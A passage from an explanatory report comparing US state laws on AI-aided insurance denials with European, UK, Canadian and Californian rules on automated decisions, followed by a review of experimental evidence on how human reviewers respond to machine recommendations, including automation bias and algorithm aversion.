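Plans also save a great deal of money by keeping reviews short. If a plan's software proposes 1,000 denials a day and each reviewer works eight hours, the plan needs 63 reviewers to spend half an hour on each case, but only five to spend two minutes. A log of when reviewers open and close each file would help regulators detect short reviews, though a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it.

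Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI aided. Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report every quarter how many adverse decisions they issued, for which types of service, and whether they used AI or other software, as Silverboard and colleagues describe. Its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in adverse decisions. Regulators could learn from these figures that denials doubled after an insurer bought a new tool, but not whether reviewers had read the files, because AI-aided denials are counted the same way however carefully they were reviewed.

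The four designs also let the reviewer see the machine's draft before forming an opinion. Oklahoma's *external medical review and clinical expertise* is stricter for some appeals, barring the medical reviewers from using automated claim-review software.

### Denials outside the laws

Most state laws leave out administrative denials, so no neurologist would have to review the child's case if the plan refused the stay because the hospital was outside its network. Medicare Advantage plans may also refuse coverage because of network limits or because someone did not follow the prior authorization rules.

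The laws also do not always cover downcoding, which is when an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. A law about prior authorization, for example, does not apply to it. A doctor might bill $180 for a long, complex visit and receive $120, the rate for a simple one. The patient has already had the visit and may never learn of the change, so the doctor has to contest it. Software can downcode thousands of claims at a time.

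Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 1, 2026, bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record. Unusually, the law also regulates providers. According to Silverboard and colleagues, a provider may not use AI to submit a claim without a review by the provider or a billing professional. This rule addresses insurers' reasonable complaint that software can inflate a bill as easily as it can reduce one.

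Self-funded employer plans are a much larger gap. The employer pays the medical claims itself and usually hires an insurance company to administer them. ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance laws, and KFF concludes that it would probably override state AI laws on claims review as well. Two people in Seattle could have cards from the same insurer, and the same software could deny them the same scan. Washington's law would protect the one whose employer bought insurance, but probably not the one whose employer pays its own claims. Most workers with insurance through their jobs are in self-funded plans, so even identical laws in all 50 states would probably not cover most of them.

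Florida's House Bill 527, which failed in 2026, would have extended the duty beyond health insurance by requiring a qualified person to make the decision to deny other kinds of insurance claims. Health laws mostly avoid the problem of defining a qualified reviewer because legislatures can use existing medical licenses and specialties. A claim for a storm-damaged roof has no clinical peer to review it, so the legislature would have to decide whether it needs an engineer, a roofer or an ordinary claims adjuster.

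### The case for these laws and the insurers' reply

Physicians argue that denying a treatment as unnecessary is a medical judgment, so the person who makes it should have medical training and be accountable for the result. They also object to reviewers from unrelated specialties, a complaint that was common well before insurers began using AI.

Insurers reply that existing law already holds them responsible for a denial, whatever tools they used to reach it. This argument has good support. The Medicare memo makes each plan responsible for ensuring that its software follows the coverage rules. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had also issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association. According to KFF, the bulletin calls for decisions that AI makes or supports to comply with existing insurance law. Insurers can also argue that prior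 authorization has a legitimate purpose. CMS describes it as a way to contain costs and protect patients from unnecessary care, and a duty that slows every refusal has drawbacks too.

But responsibility after the fact works only if someone enforces it. A patient has to recognize that the denial was wrong, challenge it and often prove how the insurer reached it. KFF reports that members of employer health plans have not so far succeeded in suing their employers for failing to manage the plans in members' interest. The insurers' argument is therefore weakest for self-funded plans, where state laws cannot make up for this lack of enforcement. It is stronger in Medicare Advantage, which already requires clinician review and consideration of the individual patient. Records of how reviewers spent their time would help more there than another general ban on denials based solely on AI, which would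 add little.

In June 2025 many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues, and said they already met this standard. The pledge could help people in self-funded plans if the insurers that administer those plans apply it there. But it is voluntary, and "medical professional" is a broader term than "clinical peer". An insurer could count the orthopedic surgeon's 90-second approval of the draft as a review by a medical professional.

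### Whether federal law will override the states

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a national standard. Congressional Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. In July 2025 the administration recommended in its AI Action Plan that AI-related federal funds be withheld from states with "burdensome" rules. An executive order that December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the administration asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to preempt, or override, "cumbersome" state AI laws.

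None of this repealed the state denial laws. An executive order cannot strike down a state statute by itself, so the task force would have to win in court. Silverboard and colleagues wrote in late May 2026 that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare. The Washington, Arizona, Iowa and Indiana laws took effect on schedule that June and July.

The framework would also preserve states' power to enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. According to KFF, it is unclear whether state rules on AI in coverage decisions would survive. Much would depend on how Congress defined an AI law. Arizona's duty of independent judgment would be hard to include, because it applies to every source of advice. Washington's provisions on how insurers may use AI would be more exposed, although its separate rule that only a licensed professional may deny care could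 stand without them. Georgia's ban on AI superseding a clinical peer regulates the technology by name. A state could better protect its rule from a federal AI law by writing it as a duty of the reviewer.

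## What other laws require of human involvement

Data protection and AI laws cover many fields, including lending, hiring and public benefits. Their drafters therefore could not rely on medical licenses, as American denial laws do, and had to describe the human involvement itself.

Some of these laws restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others allow such decisions but let the person affected ask for a human review afterwards. Still others require the organization to put competent people in charge of the system, whether or not anyone complains. Several laws combine these approaches. Some of the most detailed duties do not apply yet.

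| Law | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts solely automated decisions and gives a right to human intervention | In force since May 2018 |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Allow most automated decisions, with human intervention on request | In force since February 5, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people must oversee high-risk systems | Apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as lending |
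| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person must make the final decision when the impact is high | In force for federal departments |
| California privacy regulations | A right to opt out, or an appeal to a person | Duties on automated decisions begin January 1, 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on platform complaints | In force since February 2024 |

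### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them about as seriously. The Court of Justice of the EU set out these conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

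Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the EU Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so nobody has to invoke it. An organization may let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if this is necessary for a contract with them, a law authorizes it, or they have explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

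Software may decide alone on the basis of health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European insurer that wanted a program to judge Carol Clemens's recovery by itself would have to meet one of these conditions and also fit one of the three exceptions.

Article 22 does not specify what the person who intervenes must know, which records they must read or how soon they must act.

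### When a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, since they chose whether to lend.

The Court rejected this argument. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Under the agency's reading, the applicant might have had nobody to explain the result, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

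This test measures the influence of the score, not the quality of the review. The Court set no percentage and did not have to decide what happens when careful staff nearly always agree with a score.

The case also involved two companies. If an insurer's software drafts a refusal and the insurer's own employee signs it, there is no gap between companies to close, so the dispute is about whether the employee was really involved.

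### What an explanation must contain

A person who asks for human intervention needs to know what to complain about. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency later gave her information, including a score, that showed very good credit. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the Viennese court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

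According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its ruling in the case, the agency had to describe to the customer the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

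An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to disclose more, including the formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court's version of the explanation is easier for a customer to read, but it gives her less information for checking the agency's account.

The suggestion about different data has a further weakness. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have received the loan if she earned €200 more a month. She now knows how she might succeed next time, but not whether this refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations of this kind can at most reveal an error somewhere among similar cases. They identify three kinds of evidence that should reverse a refusal by the lender's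 own standards:

- The lender has a fact wrong, such as her salary.
- It ignored a fact that would have changed the result, such as a signed contract for better-paid work.
- Other models with equally good support would have approved her, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

A reviewer with the file and the applicant's documents can look for the first two, but the third requires someone who can run other models, which a loan officer usually can't do.

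Stewart (2026) makes a similar argument in *Beyond Explanation*, based on 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, while those with at least some access won 101 of 109. This is weak evidence that access helped them win. Stewart coded every case alone and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which would be easier for people with strong cases. Stewart attributes the gap largely to which cases reach court.

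### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also have clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would have helped lenders, whose weakest argument under the current text is that they need software to refuse a loan.

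The member states seem reluctant to change Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group, the first compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the introductory notes to a later draft restated the individual's right. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on October 21, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explained that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions adopt a change.

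### The UK's more permissive version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary or that the applicant consented. But it must tell her about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

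UK law still restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, much as EU law does. British insurers therefore gain much less freedom to automate decisions about medical claims than lenders gain for loans.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers could exclude approvals by staff who never open the file, or accept very light checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens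 & Bolton.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses it.

### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system and the organization using it, and its oversight duties apply even if nobody objects to a decision. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

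Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This comes close to defining a qualified reviewer, but neither article requires an overseer to examine every refusal. The Act generally requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people must each verify the match.

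Article 86 lets a person who suffers a serious adverse decision ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on most of the listed kinds of high-risk system, even if an employee made the final choice. It does not give the person a right to a new decision.

The list of high-risk uses includes judging creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, including healthcare. For private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing, but not decisions on whether to pay for treatment. Software that forecast how long a patient needed nursing care could therefore be high-risk if a public authority used it, while a private insurer might argue that the same software was not.

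These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU adopted a package that delayed them. The AI part of the package dates from June 29, 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported in July that the new dates were December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as lending and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

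### Canada, California and online platforms

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in federal departments' decisions when the stakes are higher. Before using a system, a department rates its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests from level I to level IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, where the effects are usually brief and reversible, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are lasting or hard to reverse. Higher levels also bring other stricter requirements, including expert peer review of the system.

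This resembles the calculation for referral thresholds, but it classifies the whole system instead of the individual case. A level II benefit program can still issue a refusal that ruins an applicant. That applicant would have to rely on challenging the decision, and the department must tell people how to do so.

California's privacy regulations describe a reviewer most exactly. A technology counts as automated decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. For significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, the business must let people opt out of the technology. It usually doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to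 a person who meets the same three requirements and considers what they submit.

Online platforms make too many decisions for a person to check each one first, so Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires human involvement in complaints instead. If a platform removes a user's post or account, the user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform cannot decide it by automated means alone. Requiring only supervision leaves room for software to do most of the processing. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified", which could mean a lawyer for one complaint and someone who understands a regional dialect for another. Small companies are generally exempt, and users of larger platforms can also go to an outside dispute body.

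### Can a token human avoid the law?

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an article from a London barristers' chambers, points out that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers. If a decision falls outside the law because a clerk clicked "refuse", the cheapest way to comply is to hire clerks who approve automated refusals with little or no review. The rule would then increase wage costs without protecting anyone.

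European privacy regulators rejected this reading in joint guidelines revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. According to a Mondaq commentary on the SCHUFA ruling, a bank employee's decision likewise avoids Article 22 only if it involves real deliberation.

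The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. An organization that relies on human involvement may therefore need evidence of what its reviewers did. The GDPR's accountability principle supports this, since it requires organizations to be able to demonstrate compliance.

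*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly advises local government in Britain that human review should be timely, competent and meaningful rather than a token gesture.

These answers defeat the objection in principle, but someone still has to discover that the review was token. A refused applicant sees a letter with an employee's name on it and can't tell that the employee spent 20 seconds on her case. Unless she complains or a regulator inspects the lender's records, the lender can evade the rules by using a token reviewer.

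Canada's directive and the AI Act avoid much of this problem because they can apply even when a human is involved, so an organization that pays for a useless reviewer keeps all its duties. The Canadian directive covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it. A credit-scoring system stays on the AI Act's high-risk list even when a loan officer signs the refusals.

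### One refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a self-employed baker asks a large lender for 20,000, in euros, pounds or dollars, to buy an oven. The lender's own model gives her a score of 41, below the cutoff of 50. A loan officer sees the score and confirms the refusal after 20 seconds without opening her file. The score is low because the lender has mixed up her account with that of another customer of the same name, who missed several payments.

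In the EU, the officer's click probably does not count as human involvement, so the lender needs one of Article 22's exceptions. It would argue that automation is necessary for the contract, and the baker could reply that a loan officer was available to read the file. If the lender wins that argument, the baker can still ask for a person to intervene and can show that the missed payments were not hers. If the lender had bought the score from an agency, she might have to deal with both companies, because the agency could correct the score but only the lender could grant the loan. The lender might also not know why the score was low.

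In the UK, the lender needs no exception unless it used sensitive data. It still has to tell the baker about the automated decision and give her access to human intervention. She would probably get the mistake corrected after the refusal, as in the EU. The main difference is that an EU regulator could stop the lender from automating such refusals at all.

California's rules will apply to her partly because she is borrowing for a business. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, which includes most data from household loan applications. It also largely exempts the use of credit reports. From January 1, 2027, the lender will have to notify her before using the technology and let her either opt out or appeal. On appeal, the reviewer would have to consider her evidence about the other customer.

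The table compares what these rules, and the others above, ask of the person who reviews a decision or oversees the system.

| Rule | Knowledge | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as regulators read it | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | No minimum | To change the decision |
| UK | "Meaningful" involvement, not defined further | Not specified | No minimum | Not specified |
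| California | How to interpret and use the output | The output, other relevant information and, on appeal, the person's evidence | No minimum | To change the decision |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias | Output that the overseer can interpret | No minimum, but "necessary support" | To disregard or reverse the output |
| Canada, levels III and IV | Training in the system | Not specified | No minimum | To make the final decision |
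| Digital Services Act | "Appropriately qualified" | Not specified | No minimum | To supervise complaint decisions |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time, and neither do the five American state laws. A regulator could argue that nobody can consider "all relevant data" in 20 seconds, and the AI Act's "necessary support" could include a manageable caseload. But a reviewer with the training and authority can still have 200 files to finish in a day.

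If the loan officer had spent ten minutes on the baker's file and missed the mix-up, that would probably count as meaningful involvement, so Article 22, the UK safeguards and California's opt-out and appeal would no longer apply. The baker could still require the lender to correct its records, but none of these three sets of rules would oblige it to have anyone reconsider her loan. In American health insurance, by contrast, people can appeal a denial whether a person or a machine made it.

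## How reviewers respond to a machine's recommendation

A reviewer with the right training, the full file and the power to disagree can still confirm a wrong denial. Whether a review protects anyone also depends on how people judge a case after a machine has proposed an answer. Researchers have studied this in experiments with doctors, loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers, but apparently not with the clinicians who review health insurance denials. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of work.

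### What the reviewer sees and does

The reviewer's screen typically shows the request, the recommendation and supporting material, such as a score, a machine-written summary, highlighted passages or a draft letter. The reviewer accepts the recommendation, overrides it or asks for more information.

The layout of the screen steers the reviewer's attention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a hospital system whose software looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays a bright orange alert and marks the suspicious area with a heat map. Other scans keep their place in the queue and get a grey indicator.

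Agreeing with a machine's recommendation is usually less work than disagreeing. A reviewer may be able to accept a drafted denial with one click, but to override it she has to find contrary evidence in the file, and her employer may also require a written reason or a supervisor's approval. If she has 60 cases left that day, time pressure gives her a reason to agree that is unrelated to the patient.

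### Four ways a recommendation changes the judgment

Suppose a doctor would approve 21 more days in the nursing facility after reading Carol Clemens's file without a forecast. If she sees a forecast of 7 days before reading the file, she may approve only 12. This effect is called anchoring, because she considers the evidence but her estimate stays too close to the number she saw first.

A reviewer with automation bias accepts a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. As summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained this bias as a problem of attention. People skip the independent check most often when they have many other things to think about. The habit can be hard to break because it usually does no harm. If the software is right 98 times in 100, most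 checks find nothing. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally models this problem for recruiters and argues that a more accurate tool could lead to worse joint decisions because people have less reason to stay alert.

Selective agreement means accepting advice that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who thinks most back scans are a waste of money will readily confirm the denial of a scan but question a recommendation to approve one. She may override the software often and look independent, but her overrides follow her opinions rather than the software's errors.

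People can also trust the software too little. In experiments, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake often discounted its later advice, even when it still did better than the human alternative. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has seen the software issue one absurd denial may go on to reverse several sound ones.

Automation bias leads reviewers to override too few of the machine's recommendations, and algorithm aversion leads them to override too many. A team could have both problems and still have an unremarkable average override rate, because the two errors can offset each other.

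### How many errors a review removes and adds

Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong denials, but also 5% of the 900 correct ones. This leaves 60 wrong denials and creates 45 wrong approvals, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 105.

The review can still be worthwhile, because a wrong denial usually does more harm than a wrong approval. Only the catch rate varies in the table. The illustrative costs are the same as those for the referral threshold: $8,000 for a wrong denial, $3,000 for a wrong approval and $60 per review.

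| Catch rate | Wrong denials left | Wrong approvals created | Total errors | Net benefit of review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 135 | −$115,000 |
| 20% | 80 | 45 | 125 | −$35,000 |
| 40% | 60 | 45 | 105 | $125,000 |
| 70% | 30 | 45 | 75 | $365,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 55 | $525,000 |

On these figures, review is worth its cost once the reviewer catches about 24% of the wrong denials. It reduces the total number of errors only above 45%. More generally, let p be the share of proposed denials that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the share of correct denials that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors when

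p × d > (1 − p) × f.

As software improves, the share of correct denials that a reviewer reverses (f) matters more. If only 20 of the 1,000 denials are wrong, a reviewer who reverses 5% of the other 980 creates 49 wrong approvals, more than the 20 errors she could correct. Accurate software needs a reviewer who rarely reverses a correct denial, or a referral rule that sends her only the doubtful cases.

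The catch rate and the rate of mistaken reversals often rise together, because a reviewer who doubts every denial will reverse more correct denials as well as more wrong ones. Suppose a stern warning about the software raises the catch rate from 40% to 70% but raises mistaken reversals from 5% to 15%. The reviewer now creates 135 wrong approvals, and the net benefit falls from $125,000 to $95,000. A remedy has to help reviewers tell wrong denials from correct ones, because only making them more skeptical can backfire.

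The agreement rate doesn't show how many wrong denials a reviewer catches. The reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong denials overrides 85 recommendations in 1,000. A colleague who overrode 85 at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only eight or nine of the wrong denials.

### Clinicians who use language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured what happens when a physician is right and the machine is wrong. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

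In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The last comparison is based on very few decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians may have found a passage convincing because they were already unsure. Still, it suggests a danger for insurance reviews. A draft denial might accurately quote "walked 20 feet with assistance" from the nursing notes. The quotation would make the denial look well founded without showing that the patient can manage at home.

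The 65% figure also overstates the share of errors a reviewer would catch, because it covers only physicians who had already found the right answer. If a reviewer would reach the right answer alone in 70% of the cases the software gets wrong, and keeps that answer 65% of the time, she catches about 46% of the errors.

Training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomized trial of doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For six fictitious cases, one group received error-free suggestions and the other received some that contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the tool, and the group given flawed suggestions scored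 significantly lower.

Specialist experience helps more, but even very experienced readers are much less accurate when the machine is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. If insurance reviewers behaved the same way, inexperienced ones would catch about 20% of wrong denials and very experienced ones about 45%. At the costs given above, review would lose money with the inexperienced reviewers but would clearly be worth having with the very experienced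 ones.

Pathologists in another experiment were much less easily swayed. They estimated whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that they switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 harmful switches as a share of all 560 assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that pathologists caught 93% of the AI's errors.

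### Does the combination beat the software alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of older research. According to MIT Sloan, the meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two did alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, puts the average gap at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI can still do better than people without it while falling short of the AI alone, so Martech Zone misreads the finding when it says the combination was worse than "either working alone".

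The experiments in the meta-analysis ran from January 2020 to June 2023, so they mostly predate the use of language models in medicine. Newer medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on machine second opinions, reports that doctors in a trial that year by Everett and colleagues did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they received its opinion before or after forming their own. The paper also reports that these doctors did not clearly beat the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate than their model either.

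These averages cast doubt on whether adding a person always helps, but they do not settle whether a person should review denials, because they usually treat all mistakes alike. In the example of 1,000 denials, the reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong ones produces more errors overall than the software alone, but spares 40 people a wrong denial. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results from combining people and AI on tasks where people already outperformed the AI, which could include the unusual cases that a good referral rule picks out.

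### The European Commission's test of human overseers

EU law relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this oversight works. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the people chosen had done well in an earlier task.

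Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and gave higher grades to men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when the grades clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion and reject automation bias as the explanation.

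The discriminatory grades still changed who was successful. Participants without AI tended to favor women, those with the fair model showed no clear gender preference, and those with the generic model favored men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians. People can disregard a machine's recommendations much of the time and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions.

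Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the generic model more when it matched their own preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. In their statistical analysis, people's preferences affected their choices about as strongly with either model as without one. This shows that overseers' biases affect their decisions, but not that the machine strengthens those biases. Earlier studies that the paper cites do report that people rely more on advice that confirms their beliefs.

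### When people did correct the machine

In an encouraging older example from child-welfare screening, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score for each report. A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues later found that the same tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and that workers narrowed it to 9%.

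Overrides can also introduce unfairness, the opposite of their effect among the hotline workers. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where the state used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Lee and colleagues' own experiment is one of the largest in a real workplace. During one admissions season at a selective US university, officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with a model's score from 1 to 10. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which score to display. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the scores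 as cutoffs or as recommendations to admit or reject. The result is good evidence that experts can treat a score as one input among many. It does not show whether they would resist a refusal drafted by a machine, or whether their decisions were right.

The lending evidence is closer to the review of a denial. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, evaluators received an algorithm's recommendation on each loan, and some also saw its main reasons. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that seeing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more selective. They noticed when the reasons contradicted each other. Wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in risky approvals, and evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. Lu also found that too much disagreement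 made decisions worse. The interview doesn't include effect sizes.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clot-detection software's positive findings in the first year of using it, and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the software was reliable or stopped checking it as carefully, and it can be difficult to tell which. Some radiologists still rejected about half of its positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's result could depend on who read the scan.

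### Skill, time, information and authority

Reviewers can fail to correct the same error for different reasons. In the case of the child whose health plan refused hospital monitoring for seizures, an orthopedic surgeon might not know why home monitoring was unsafe. A neurologist might know but have only 90 seconds to review the case. Another might have plenty of time but see only a summary that left out the child's breathing problems. A fourth reviewer might see the problem and sign the denial anyway because her manager watches her approval rate.

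A plan can separate these causes by giving reviewers the same difficult case under different conditions.

| Change to the review | If the error is now caught, the likely problem was |
|---|---|
| The same reviewer gets more time | Time |
| The same reviewer gets the full file or a call with the treating doctor | Information |
| The same reviewer gives a private opinion that her manager will not see | Authority |
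| A specialist gets the same file and the same time | Skill |

In the mammography experiment, more experienced readers resisted more wrong suggestions under the same conditions, which is evidence about the role of skill. The most useful field evidence on the other causes comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies a Chinese small-business lender where software recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then speaks with the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

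On average, the officers earned the lender more than the software's terms would have. The gain was larger when their notes recorded facts the software lacked, such as a family's willingness to help the borrower or the explanation for a lawsuit. It was smaller when officers had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, when they shared a hometown with the borrower, and when they worked at peak hours or around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues use as signs of fatigue.

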